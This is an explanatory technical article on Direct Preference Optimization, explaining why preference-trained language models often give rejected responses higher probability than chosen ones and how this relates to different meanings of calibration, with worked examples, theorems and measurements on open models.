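# When preference-trained language models give rejected responses higher probability than chosen ones, and what this says about calibration

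## Log probabilities, reward margins and the meanings of calibration

Most chat models go through preference training late in their development. Developers take a language model that can already follow instructions and fine-tune it on pairs of answers to the same prompt, where a rater has marked one answer as better. The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), first fits a separate reward model that scores answers, then uses reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce answers that score highly. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) replaced both steps with a single loss function that works on the language model directly. This method, DPO, needs less computation and is easier to implement. Developers have used DPO or a variant to train models including Zephyr, Llama 3 Instruct and Tülu 2, according to *Direct Alignment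 Algorithms*, a chapter of Lambert's book on RLHF.

The better answer in each pair is called the chosen response, and the other the rejected response. After preference training, models often give the rejected response a higher probability than the chosen one, even when the training logs show a clear margin in the chosen response's favour. This can happen because the margin measures how far training has moved the two responses' probabilities relative to each other, regardless of which ended up higher. Whether it also amounts to bad calibration depends on the meaning of "calibration", which has at least three uses in this literature.

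### The log probability of a response

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the tokens so far. The probability of a whole response is the product of these numbers over its tokens, and taking natural logarithms turns the product into a sum:

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{t} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

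Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the response, $y_t$ is its token at position $t$, and $\pi$ is the model (often called the "policy" in papers, a term from reinforcement learning). Log probabilities are never above zero, and values closer to zero mean the response is more probable.

A response of 130 tokens, each with a probability of about 0.37, has a log probability of −130, or a probability of about 3.5 × 10⁻⁵⁷. Numbers this small are normal because even a very good answer is one of an enormous number of texts that the model could produce, and every other wording of the same answer takes some of the probability. A response's log probability is therefore not very informative by itself, so researchers compare responses with each other. A difference of 1 in log probability is a factor of 2.7 in probability, and a difference of 5 is a factor of 148.

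Differences in length distort such comparisons. Each token adds a negative term, so long responses tend to have lower log probabilities than short ones whatever their quality, and in preference data the chosen response is usually the longer one. One remedy is to divide by the number of tokens. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, report results both ways but question the length-normalised version because it is unclear how to sample from it. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, argue that the average per token is closer to what guides generation, and point to its use in beam search, a decoding method that keeps several candidate texts and extends the best. Each group is probably right about a different use. A model that samples token by token produces responses at rates given by the product of their token probabilities,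 while a procedure that ranks finished candidates often uses the average. As Lambert notes, the DPO loss uses the sum, so the sum is the natural default for studying what DPO does.

### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

*DPO Trainer*, a documentation page for Hugging Face's TRL training library, gives a short example of a preference pair, with the prompt "The sky is", the chosen response "blue." and the rejected response "green." Most real pairs are longer, and the better answer is less obvious. Ideally, many raters would judge each pair and the dataset would record how they split. Chen and colleagues point out that the vast majority of datasets either have a single rater or release only the aggregate verdict. In these datasets, a pair on which raters would split 55 to 45 looks the same as one on which everybody agrees.

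To get from verdicts to numbers, DPO borrows a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons. It supposes that each response has a hidden score, the reward $r$, and that the chance of a rater preferring one response over another depends on the gap between their scores:

$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

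The subscripts stand for winner (chosen) and loser (rejected). Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1.5 gives 0.82 and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. Adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change the probability. For this reason, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains, only the gap between two scores determines a probability, and a single reward score is not the probability that a response is correct.

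### The DPO loss

RLHF looks for the model that earns the highest expected reward, minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model. The reference model is a frozen copy of the language model from before preference training. The penalty is a number beta ($\beta$) times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The best possible solution to this problem has a closed form, which is easiest to read in log probabilities. Write $\ell_{\text{ref}}(y)$ for the log probability of a response under the reference model and $\ell^*(y)$ for its log probability under the ideal model:

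$$\ell^*(y) = \ell_{\text{ref}}(y) + \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta} - \log Z(x)$$

In words: take the reference model's log probability for each response, raise or lower it according to the reward, and subtract $\log Z(x)$ so that the probabilities sum to one. Computing $Z(x)$ is hopeless in practice, because it is a sum over all possible responses. Rafailov and colleagues got around this by solving the equation for the reward:

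$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big(\ell^*(y) - \ell_{\text{ref}}(y)\big) + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the troublesome last term cancels. What remains contains nothing but log probabilities. Put the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in the place of the ideal one, take the negative logarithm of the probability of the rater's verdict, and the result is the DPO loss for one pair:

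$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta_w - \Delta_l)\big), \qquad \Delta_w = \ell_\theta(y_w) - \ell_{\text{ref}}(y_w), \quad \Delta_l = \ell_\theta(y_l) - \ell_{\text{ref}}(y_l)$$

Training minimises the average of this loss over all pairs. Each $\Delta$ is the response's current log probability, $\ell_\theta$, minus its log probability before preference training, $\ell_{\text{ref}}$. Papers usually write it equivalently as the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. At the first step the trained model and the reference model are identical, so both $\Delta$ values are zero and every pair has a loss of −log 0.5, or 0.69. This initial loss is the same regardless of which response the reference model gave higher probability, or by how much.

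Beta has two roles that are easy to confuse. In the RLHF problem, it sets how strongly the model is penalised for moving away from the reference model. In the loss, it converts changes in log probability into reward. At 0.1, the default of Rafailov and colleagues, a shift of 10 in log probability relative to the reference model counts as one unit of reward. They used 0.5 for their summarisation experiments.

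### One pair, worked through

Suppose the reference model gives the chosen response a log probability of −120 and the rejected response −100. After training with a beta of 0.1, the trained model gives them −130 and −125.

The chosen response's log probability has changed by −10 and the rejected one's by −25. Multiplying each change by beta gives the implicit rewards, −1.0 and −2.5, and subtracting the second from the first gives a reward margin of 1.5. The implied probability that a rater prefers the chosen response is σ(1.5) = 0.82, and the loss is −log 0.82 = 0.20, down from 0.69. By all three measures, training has gone well for this pair. But the rejected response's log probability is −125 and the chosen one's is −130, so the trained model still gives the rejected response e⁵, or about 148, times the probability of the chosen one.

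The table sets the quantities beside the names under which TRL logs them.

| Quantity | How to compute it | Name in TRL's logs | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probability of the chosen response | sum over its tokens, trained model | logps/chosen | −130 |
| Log probability of the rejected response | sum over its tokens, trained model | logps/rejected | −125 |
| Implicit reward, chosen | beta × change from the reference model | rewards/chosen | −1.0 |
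| Implicit reward, rejected | beta × change from the reference model | rewards/rejected | −2.5 |
| Reward margin | chosen reward minus rejected reward | rewards/margins | 1.5 |
| Reward accuracy | share of pairs with a positive margin | rewards/accuracies | pair counts as correct |
| Ranking accuracy | share of pairs where the chosen response is at least as probable as the rejected one | none | pair counts as wrong |

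Most of the confusion starts with the last two rows. Both metrics have "accuracy" in the name and are percentages over the same pairs, yet this pair counts as correct under one and incorrect under the other. Hugging Face lists reward accuracy among the logged metrics but not ranking accuracy. Chen and colleagues explicitly distinguish the two and consider ranking accuracy more important in practice, since users receive text sampled from the trained model, not from the ratio between it and the reference model. They don't recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of a model's quality, and note that a model that classifies preference pairs well might still write poor text.

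Subtracting the average log probability of the rejected responses from that of the chosen ones does not give the ranking accuracy. If the chosen response leads by 30 in one pair and trails by 5 in another, the average lead is 12.5, but half the pairs are in the wrong order. Hugging Face's documentation describes logps/chosen as the average log probability that the model assigns to the tokens of the chosen response, which could mean an average over tokens or over examples. You can usually tell which from the size of the number, because −130 is plausible as the total for a response but not as the average for a token.

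The reward metrics also confuse newcomers. In *DPO*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum, a user whose rewards/chosen had risen to 15 and rewards/rejected had fallen to −35 asked what the numbers meant, since they were clearly not probabilities. Someone explained that they are scaled differences in log probability between the trained model and the reference model. If the scaling factor, beta, were 0.1 (the user didn't give theirs), the chosen response's log probability would be 150 higher than under the reference model, and the rejected response's 350 lower.

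### Inverted pairs and likelihood displacement

The trained model gives the rejected response in the example pair a higher log probability than the chosen one, which makes this an inverted pair. The chosen response's log probability also dropped from −120 to −130 while the loss fell, which is likelihood displacement. Inversion compares two responses at one point in training, whereas displacement compares the same response at two points. Either can occur without the other, as the four rows of invented numbers below illustrate. Every row has a margin of 1.5 and a loss of 0.20.

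| Case | Reference model (chosen / rejected) | Trained model (chosen / rejected) | Change in chosen | More probable after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted and displaced | −120 / −100 | −130 / −125 | −10 | rejected, by e⁵ |
| Inverted only | −120 / −100 | −115 / −110 | +5 | rejected, by e⁵ |
| Displaced only | −100 / −105 | −110 / −130 | −10 | chosen, by e²⁰ |
| Neither | −100 / −105 | −95 / −115 | +5 | chosen, by e²⁰ |

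The loss and the margin alone are not enough to tell these cases apart. A plot of logps/chosen from the first step would show displacement, at least on average. Finding inverted pairs requires comparing the chosen and rejected log probabilities within each pair.

Training causes displacement. Lambert describes the usual pattern as a fall in the probability of both responses, with the rejected one falling further, and Hugging Face likewise says that the margin typically widens because the rejected response loses probability rather than because the chosen one gains it. The inversion in the example, by contrast, existed before training. The reference model gave the rejected response e²⁰ (about 485 million) times the probability of the chosen one, and training cut that factor to 148. This is a very large correction, but the order would reverse only once the margin passed 2.0.

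In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) subtract the rejected response's log probability from the chosen one's. In the example, this difference rises from −20 to −5. They use the term "undesirable solution space" for the set of models whose difference is above the reference model's but still below zero. The word "undesirable" is debatable, since the trained model is much closer to the rater's verdict than the reference model was, but the definition is exact. It identifies inverted pairs that training has improved but not corrected.

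The factor of 148 is weak evidence about what the model actually produces, because both responses have probabilities below 10⁻⁵⁴ and the model will almost certainly never produce either one word for word. Length normalisation can also reverse their order. If the chosen response has 130 tokens and the rejected one 100, their average log probabilities per token are −1.0 and −1.25, which puts the chosen response ahead.

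### Three meanings of calibration

Calibration ordinarily describes forecasts. When a calibrated forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain, it rains on 80% of those days. For preference-trained models, the word can refer to several kinds of forecast, and one of its uses does not involve forecasts at all.

Preference calibration concerns the probability implied by the reward margin. If a model is calibrated in this sense, then among comparisons where the implied probability for a response is 0.82, raters prefer that response 82% of the time. In the example pair, if 82 out of 100 raters would side with the chosen response, the implied probability is exactly right, even though the model gives the rejected response a higher probability. The implied probability depends only on how much the log probabilities changed from the reference model.

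Answer calibration is the match between a model's confidence in its answers and how often they are correct. For example, 70% of the answers that a calibrated model gives with 70% confidence are right. The confidence can be the probability of an answer letter in a multiple-choice test, or a percentage that the model states in words. The log probability of a long free-form response is a poor substitute for either, because the model divides its probability among all the ways to phrase the same claim. Even when the two responses are just the letters A and B, an inverted pair is a mistake but not necessarily a miscalibration. If the right answer is A and the model gives 0.4 to A and 0.6 to B, it gets this question wrong, but it is still calibrated if 60% of the answers to which it gives 0.6 are correct.

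In one sense of calibration, a model's likelihoods should rank texts by quality, so that the better of two summaries of the same article has the higher log probability. Zhao, Khalman and colleagues (2022), in *Calibrating Sequence likelihood Improves Conditional Language Generation*, observed that models trained in the standard way give high probability to plausible texts but often fail to rank their own outputs by quality, and they described such likelihoods as uncalibrated. One symptom they cite is that beam search produces worse final output when the number of candidates it considers increases beyond a certain point. This sense of calibration concerns only order and does not compare stated probabilities with frequencies. A pair in which the rejected response has the higher probability violates it directly, provided that the rater was right about which response was better.

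Of the three meanings of calibration, an inverted pair directly violates only the one that requires better responses to have higher probability. There is also the least reason to expect this kind of calibration by default, because ordinary language-model training fits the frequencies of text, and frequent statements are not necessarily good answers. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. Developers may well want the model to know about the misconception, but they do not want it to assert the misconception in half of its replies. A model that reproduced the frequencies would do so, and it would be well calibrated as a forecaster of human text while ordering its answers badly. Whether models with many inverted pairs also tend to be miscalibrated as forecasters of raters' preferences or of their own correctness is a separate empirical question.

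### Expected calibration error

The usual measure for calibration of forecasts is the expected calibration error (ECE), which *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) credits to Naeini and colleagues. Sort $n$ predictions into $M$ bins by their stated probability, and in each bin $B_m$ compare the average stated probability with the frequency of the event:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n} \,\big|\, \text{freq}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m) \,\big|$$

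If 60 predictions average 0.82 and 70% of them come true, while the other 40 average 0.55 and 55% come true, the ECE is 0.6 × 0.12 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.072. When each bin holds many pairs, one verdict per pair is enough, so binning also works without multiple raters. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) uses ECE this way on reward models.

Preference datasets list the chosen response first, so if we record only the probability that the chosen response wins, the observed win rate is 100% in every bin and comparing it with the forecasts is useless. *RewardUQ* (2026) therefore enters each pair twice, once in each order, with opposite labels. A forecast of 0.82 that the chosen response wins then also appears as a forecast of 0.18 that the rejected one wins.

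Calibration in this sense is separate from ordering the rewards correctly. If a model has a small positive margin on every pair, so that each implied probability is 0.51, its reward accuracy is 100% but its ECE is 0.49. A model with a margin of zero on every pair has an ECE of zero but gives no information about which response is better. The sample code in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses separate functions to compute DPO's pair accuracy and to bin reward models' predictions. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) reported that image and text classifiers can become less calibrated during training while their classification error falls.

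Temperature scaling, a standard way to correct miscalibration, divides all of a classifier's raw scores by one constant fitted on held-out data. This changes the stated probabilities but not the classifier's accuracy. One can adjust beta in the same way when computing preference probabilities from a finished DPO model. With the example's four log probabilities unchanged, raising beta from 0.1 to 0.5 increases the margin to 7.5 and the implied preference probability from 0.82 to 0.9994, which would be badly overconfident if one rater in five disagreed. The rejected response is still 148 times as probable as the chosen one.

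## What theory says the training loss fixes and leaves open

The DPO loss for a pair depends on a single number, the reward margin, and the margin depends only on the difference between two changes in log probability. Adding the same amount $k$ to both responses' log probabilities therefore has no effect on the loss:

$$\beta\big((\Delta_w + k) - (\Delta_l + k)\big) = \beta\,(\Delta_w - \Delta_l)$$

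The example pair from the previous section ended training with log-probabilities of −130 for the chosen response and −125 for the rejected one. A model that gave them −230 and −225 would have the same margin of 1.5 and the same loss of 0.20, although both responses would be e¹⁰⁰ times less probable. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, describe this as under-specification, because such a loss defines the ideal model only by the difference between the two responses and leaves its behaviour on each one open. Guo, Li and Chen (2025) call this "likelihood underdetermination" and link it to the tendency of models trained this way to produce outputs that deviate from the expected patterns.

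When both responses lose probability, other responses must gain it, and a loss on a fixed set of pairs has no term for those other responses. Cho notes in the blog post *Fixing DPO but I have a dinner reservation …* that nothing in such a loss makes the responses in the dataset more probable than an arbitrary sequence. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, give a minimal example for a related loss, and it applies equally to DPO. A prompt has three possible responses, and the data compare only the first two. Training then fixes only the ratio between those two. If the ideal ratio is 3 to 1, a model that splits its probability 60%, 20% and 20% has the same loss as one that splits it 3%, 1% and 96%. If the comparisons covered all three responses, the ratios would determine every probability, because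 the probabilities must sum to one. Real datasets usually have only one pair per prompt, and each prompt has an astronomical number of possible responses.

Which of these equally good solutions training reaches depends on the optimiser and on how the network's shared weights couple the two responses, so training logs are a better guide to the outcome than the loss function. The loss does constrain which of the two responses is more probable, but only relative to their order in the reference model.

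### How low the loss must go to reverse a pair

Suppose the reference model gives the rejected response a log probability higher than the chosen one's by $c$. Write $d$ for the chosen response's lead in the trained model, $\ell_\theta(y_w) - \ell_\theta(y_l)$, which is negative for an inverted pair. Regrouping the four log probabilities in the margin gives

$$\text{margin} = \beta\,(d + c)$$

The order is right when $d$ is at least zero, which means a margin of at least $\beta c$. Since the loss falls as the margin grows, this is the same as

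$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} \le -\log \sigma(\beta c)$$

This is Theorem 4.1 of Chen and colleagues. With a beta of 0.1, a pair with $c = 20$ needs a margin of at least 2, which is equivalent to a loss of at most 0.127. A pair with $c = 100$ needs a margin of at least 10. If training raises the second pair's margin to 5, the implied preference probability is 0.993 and the loss has dropped from 0.69 to 0.0067, but the chosen response's log-probability is still 50 below the rejected one's.

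The theorem also applies to pairs that the reference model ordered correctly, where $c$ is negative. At $c = -20$, the order stays correct up to a loss of 2.13, so training can move the pair by 20 in the wrong direction before inverting it. A pair that has moved in the wrong direction but has not inverted counts as correct for ranking accuracy and wrong for reward accuracy, the reverse of the earlier example.

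Chen and colleagues conclude that DPO may have almost no chance of correcting the order, even where the reference model's error is "mild". The error can be mild per token and still add up, since a gap of 0.2 per token over 100 tokens gives $c = 20$. They also find that the pairs that were hardest to learn were substantially longer than the easy ones. But some of these gaps are hardly errors. If the chosen response has 20 more tokens than the rejected one, at a log probability of about −1 each, the extra length alone produces $c = 20$, whatever the model has learned about quality.

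The gradient explains why training tends to stop short of the threshold. Each pair's contribution is proportional to $\beta\,\sigma(-\text{margin})$. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) reproduces this formula from the original DPO paper. The factor $\sigma(-\text{margin})$ is 0.5 at the start, 0.12 at a margin of 2 and 0.0067 at a margin of 5. At a beta of 0.1, a pair with $c = 100$ needs a margin of 10, so it must cover the second half of the distance at less than a seventieth of its initial weight. Raising beta doesn't shorten the distance, which is $c$ in log probability whatever beta is. At a beta of 0.5, a pair with $c = 20$ would need a margin of 10 instead of 2, and its weight would become very small long before it reached that margin.

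A second blog post, Cho's *Continued musing on DPO*, reaches the same threshold more simply. Cho, who also co-authored the paper by Chen and colleagues, replaces the logistic loss with a hinge loss that is exactly zero once the chosen response's lead is at least as large as in the reference model. For a pair with $c = 20$, a lead of −20 is enough. For a pair that the reference model already ranked correctly with a lead of 20, the trained model must keep a lead of at least 20. Cho also observes that the requirement depends on how sharply the reference model separates the responses, as well as on how it ranks them. A reference model with the same ranking but log probabilities twice as far apart would double every $c$.

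Because DPO training starts from the reference model, the logistic loss that people actually use starts at 0.69 for every pair. Pairs in the wrong order therefore get as much weight as the others at first, though the model must change more to put them in the right order. He also argues that the loss starts at or near zero and that most pairs teach the model very little, which is true of the hinge version but not of the logistic one.

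### The ideal solution can leave pairs inverted

So far the obstacle could be a lack of training. Suppose instead that training works perfectly and that the data record how raters split, with a share $\alpha$ preferring the chosen response. For a margin $m$, the average loss over raters is

$$-\alpha \log \sigma(m) - (1-\alpha)\log \sigma(-m)$$

Its derivative is $\sigma(m) - \alpha$, so the minimum is where $\sigma(m) = \alpha$. At that point the implied preference probability equals the share of raters, which is perfect preference calibration. The margin is then the log-odds of the preference, $\log(\alpha/(1-\alpha))$, and solving for the chosen response's lead gives

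$$\ell^*(y_w) - \ell^*(y_l) = -c + \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

This is Theorem 3.1 of Chen and colleagues, written in logarithms. The ideal model's gap is the reference model's gap plus a shift that depends on how strongly raters agree. If $c = 20$, beta is 0.1 and 70% of raters prefer the chosen response, the shift is 8.5. The chosen response is then still behind by 11.5, which makes the rejected one about 100,000 times as probable. With the same $c$ and beta, the order reverses only if more than 88% of raters prefer the chosen response.

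For other values of $c$, still with a beta of 0.1, the requirements are:

| Reference model's gap in favour of the rejected response ($c$) | Margin needed for the right order | Loss needed | Share of raters needed at the ideal solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.474 | 62% |
| 20 | 2 | 0.127 | 88% |
| 50 | 5 | 0.0067 | 99.3% |
| 100 | 10 | 0.000045 | 99.995% |

A model can therefore be perfectly calibrated on preferences and still give the rejected response higher probability than the chosen one. In the case with 70% agreement, perfect calibration requires this inversion. To give the chosen response higher probability, the model would need an implied preference probability of at least 0.88, which overstates the raters' agreement by at least 18 percentage points. A developer could get both the order and the preference probability right by lowering beta to about 0.042 or less, which lets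 the model move further from the reference model for the same margin.

Chen and colleagues derive the same formula for RLHF, so this result does not come from DPO skipping the reward model. Their proof assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, but Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues show that the ideal solutions of DPO and RLHF are the same even when that assumption fails, as long as the best-fitting rewards are finite.

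No training run reaches the ideal solution exactly, but coming close to it still limits how far reward accuracy can fall below its maximum. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that the shortfall in reward accuracy, which it calls contextual preference accuracy, is at most the square root of twice the excess loss. The excess loss is the average loss minus the lowest value that any predictor could reach. If it is 0.005, reward accuracy is at most 10 percentage points below its maximum. The steps of the proof also imply that, at that excess, the implied probability differs from the true share of raters by at most 5 points on average. The paper calls its bound on accuracy a calibration inequality, a statistical term for a link between two measures of error, which does not use "calibration" in any of the three senses introduced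 earlier.

Both guarantees concern preference probabilities and reward accuracy. Wills and colleagues state that a correct ordering of the changes does not imply that the chosen response is more probable, and that both responses may lose probability even when their ratio moves in the intended direction. The guarantees are also limited in practice because the excess loss is defined over the true distribution of raters' verdicts, so a low loss on the training set doesn't show that the excess loss is low.

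### One verdict per pair

That limit matters because most datasets have only one verdict per pair. The recorded share for every chosen response is then 100%, which has infinite log-odds. Because no verdict favours the rejected response, the loss for the pair keeps falling as the margin grows, and no finite margin minimises it.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues use the example of a response that 80% of people would prefer to another. If only three raters compare the two, they will all choose the preferred response about half the time. The ideal solution for such a unanimous sample gives the other response a probability of zero, regardless of beta. With the true 80% preference rate and a beta of 0.1, that response should have lost only 14 in log probability relative to the preferred one. Beta is supposed to limit how far the model moves from the reference model, but here it has no effect on the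 ideal solution.

They confirmed this in a toy experiment with three possible responses and one comparison of each pair, where the first response won both of its comparisons and the second beat the third. After 18,000 training steps, DPO put nearly all the probability on the first response at every penalty setting they tried. They left tests on language models, which are far more complicated, to future work.

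In theory, RLHF also leads to infinite rewards. According to Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, developers in practice regularise the reward model, so it underfits the verdicts and its rewards remain moderate. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model, but stopping training early still helps. Using the same weights for all pairs also helps. If many similar pairs have conflicting verdicts and the model cannot memorise each one, it has to predict something like their average, which is what preference calibration needs.

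If no two verdicts contradict each other, a model that overfitted them without limit would make each chosen response infinitely more probable than the rejected one. Its ranking accuracy on the training set would be 100%, but it would also assign a 100% chance that raters prefer the chosen response, even on pairs where one rater in five disagrees. A rise in ranking accuracy late in training can therefore come with worse preference calibration.

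Having few votes per pair also affects estimates of the best possible result. Chen and colleagues use their formula to compute an "idealised ranking accuracy", the share of pairs that perfect training would put in the right order. The calculation requires the split among raters, so they use a dataset with four votes per pair. For unanimous pairs, they add 0.001 to the losing side's share to avoid dividing by zero. At a beta of 0.1, this gives a shift of about 69 in favour of the chosen response. But if 70% of people prefer a response, four raters will all choose it 24% of the time, and the correct shift would be 8.5. The idealised figures are therefore probably too high, and they also depend on the arbitrary constant.

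The remedy of Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues is identity preference optimization (IPO). It replaces the logistic loss with a squared error around a finite target:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \Big(\Delta_w - \Delta_l - \frac{1}{2\tau}\Big)^2$$

In IPO, the constant $\tau$ plays the role of DPO's beta. At $\tau = 0.1$, the loss is lowest when the chosen response's log-probability gains exactly 5 on the rejected one's, and any further gain increases the loss. If there are two possible responses, the reference model gives each 50%, and all raters agree, DPO pushes the preferred response to 100% at any beta. IPO stops at 62% when $\tau$ is 1 and at 99.3% when it is 0.1.

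IPO's finite target prevents runaway margins, but it also leaves some pairs inverted even when the loss is zero. Chen and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the reference model's gap $c$ exceeds $1/(2\tau)$, which is 5 at a $\tau$ of 0.1. An IPO margin also doesn't translate into a preference probability the way a DPO margin does. Multiplying the target by $\tau$ always gives 0.5, so DPO's formula would give a probability of σ(0.5), or about 0.62, even where all raters agree. Finding an IPO model poorly calibrated under this formula would therefore be weak evidence about the model.

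### Preferences that the model cannot fit

The ideal solution requires that some set of scores reproduces the raters' behaviour and that the network can represent those scores. Either condition can fail, in which case the model is misspecified and more data doesn't solve the problem.

Wills and colleagues focus on the first assumption. DPO gives each response one score and treats the difference between two scores as the log-odds that one response is preferred to the other. The log-odds for A over C must therefore equal the log-odds for A over B plus those for B over C. If 70% of raters prefer A to B and 70% prefer B to C, the scores imply that 84% prefer A to C. If the real figure for A over C is also 70%, majorities still favor the order A, B, C, but no set of scores fits all three percentages. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the best fit gives 64% for A over B, 64% for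 B over C and 76% for A over C. The order is right for every pair, but each probability is off by 6 points. If preferences are circular, with 70% for A over B, B over C and C over A, the best-fitting scores are all equal and each implied probability is 50%.

The triangle-curl measures the mismatch as the average squared amount by which the log-odds fail to add up. It is zero exactly when the Bradley-Terry model holds. For a class of standard neural networks, the error from limited size can provably be made arbitrarily small by using larger networks, but the error from the mismatch remains. The proof of this lower bound requires scores and preferences that are not too extreme. The result on size assumes smoothness and shows only that a good enough network exists, not that training would find it.

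Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, study the other failure, in which preferences do follow the Bradley-Terry model but the network cannot represent the ideal solution. A language model has far fewer parameters than possible responses, so it cannot set each response's probability independently. They show that DPO then finds the closest rewards the network can express, where closeness depends on how often each pair of responses appears in the data.

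Their example has three responses with true rewards of 1, 2 and 0, so the second is best. The reference model gives each a probability of one third. The model has a single parameter $\theta$, and the probabilities are proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1, so raising the first response's probability always lowers the second's. Nearly all comparisons in the data are between the first response and the third. Raters prefer the first in 73% of these, so DPO raises $\theta$ until its implied probability for that pair is 0.73, which also lowers the probability of the second response. With a beta of 10, the probabilities become about 37%, 30% and 33%, and the average reward falls from 1.00 to 0.97, even though the data are unlimited and free of errors.

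The best response started tied with the second-best and ended up less probable. Unlike the inverted pair with $c = 20$, this pair also has the wrong implied preference probability. DPO's margin implies that 88% of raters prefer the first response to the second, but the true figure is 27%. The sign of the margin therefore partly separates the two causes of inversion. If an inverted pair has a positive margin, training moved it towards the raters' preference, but it started too far away. If the margin is negative, training moved the pair in the wrong direction, which also lowers reward accuracy.

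RLHF with the true rewards would do better in this example. It would lower $\theta$ slightly, and Gopalan and colleagues note that its average reward can never fall below the reference model's. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) similarly finds that both methods recover the optimal model under ideal conditions with unlimited data, and it attributes any gap between them with unlimited data to misspecification. It is hard to judge from a one-parameter model how much of this applies to large language models. The example proves that such reversals can occur even with unlimited clean data, but it doesn't show how common they are.

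### Does DPO optimise ranking accuracy?

Chen and colleagues write that "DPO directly optimizes for ranking accuracy", and treat the low ranking accuracies of trained models as a failure by DPO's own standard. In support, they cite their Theorem 3.1, which gives the formula for the ideal solution, and their proposition that if the reference model ranks a pair correctly and the loss is at most 0.6, the trained model does too.

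Neither result supports a claim that strong. The proposition assumes the right order from the start, and its authors call it "somewhat moot" for that reason. Theorem 3.1 includes the reference model's gap, and with $c = 20$ and 70% agreement, the ideal model ranks the pair in the wrong order. A method that optimised ranking accuracy would reverse that order.

In the analysis by Wills and colleagues, the loss is instead a stand-in for reward accuracy. They prove that any unrestricted predictor that minimises the expected loss also maximises reward accuracy, but they prove no such result for ranking accuracy. Pan and colleagues reach a compatible description without assuming the Bradley-Terry model, though they do assume that chosen and rejected responses are drawn independently. They show that DPO's ideal solution also maximises a reward minus beta times the divergence from the reference model,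 where the reward is the logarithm of how often a response occurs as chosen relative to how often it occurs as rejected. On this description, the penalty is intended to leave a pair inverted when the reference model strongly favours the rejected response and raters only mildly prefer the chosen one.

This reply is right about the expected loss, where each pair counts according to how raters really split. Chen and colleagues' claim holds literally in one setting, where each pair has a single verdict and the model is flexible enough to memorise all of them. Driving the training loss to zero would then put every pair in the right order. But this is the overfitted solution that IPO was designed to avoid, and developers normally stop training well before reaching it. The two objectives also coincide when the reference model gives both responses equal probability, and they become more similar as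 beta shrinks.

Part of the disagreement may come from a phrase in the original DPO paper, which Chen and colleagues quote as a claim about ranking. Rafailov and colleagues wrote that DPO "increases the relative log probability of preferred to dispreferred" responses. That increase can still leave the preferred response less probable than the dispreferred one, as in the example pair, where the chosen response went from 20 behind to 5 behind.

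Chen and colleagues' practical argument, that users receive text from the trained model itself, still holds after the correction, and Wills and colleagues do not present reward accuracy as a measure of the quality of generated text. Low ranking accuracy is therefore a property of the finished model, and isn't by itself evidence that DPO failed to minimise its loss. The reference model, the choice of beta and how strongly raters agree all contribute to it.

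## Measurements on released models

In 2024, Chen and colleagues measured how often 14 open models gave the rejected response a higher probability than the chosen one. The models had about 7 billion parameters or fewer and ranged from GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, to chat models such as Zephyr and Llama 2 Chat. For 1,000 random examples from each of six preference datasets, the researchers compared the two responses' log probabilities, using both the sum over tokens and the average per token. With samples of this size, the rate for each dataset has a sampling error of about three percentage points either way.

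The six datasets record quite different kinds of preference. In HH-RLHF, crowdworkers compared answers from Anthropic's models. Stanford Human Preferences treats one Reddit comment as better than another if it was posted later and still got more upvotes. StackExchange Preferences also relies on upvotes, plus whether the asker accepted the answer. In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 judged answers from four language models, and Synthetic Instruct GPT-J Pairwise consists of model-written answers throughout. AlpacaFarm's validation set has four human votes per pair, which Chen and colleagues needed to estimate the ideal accuracies discussed in the previous section. They obtained these results on AlpacaFarm, leaving out ties:

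| Model | Preference training | Per-token average: observed | Per-token average: median ideal | Sum: observed | Sum: median ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-DPO | DPO | 54% | 98% | 42% | 99% |
| Tulu-2-DPO-7B | DPO | 53% | 97% | 42% | 99% |
| Gemma-7B-IT | RLHF | 54% | 73% | 40% | 93% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | RLHF | 53% | 97% | 40% | 99% |

A ranking accuracy of 42% means 58% of the pairs are inverted. Google and Meta trained the last two models with RLHF, so the DPO loss doesn't explain their low scores. The Gemma row seems to use the base model's figures by mistake. In the full results, the base model, Gemma-7B, has figures that round to 54% and 40%, while Gemma-7B-IT has 55.6% and 39.1%, a difference too small to matter here.

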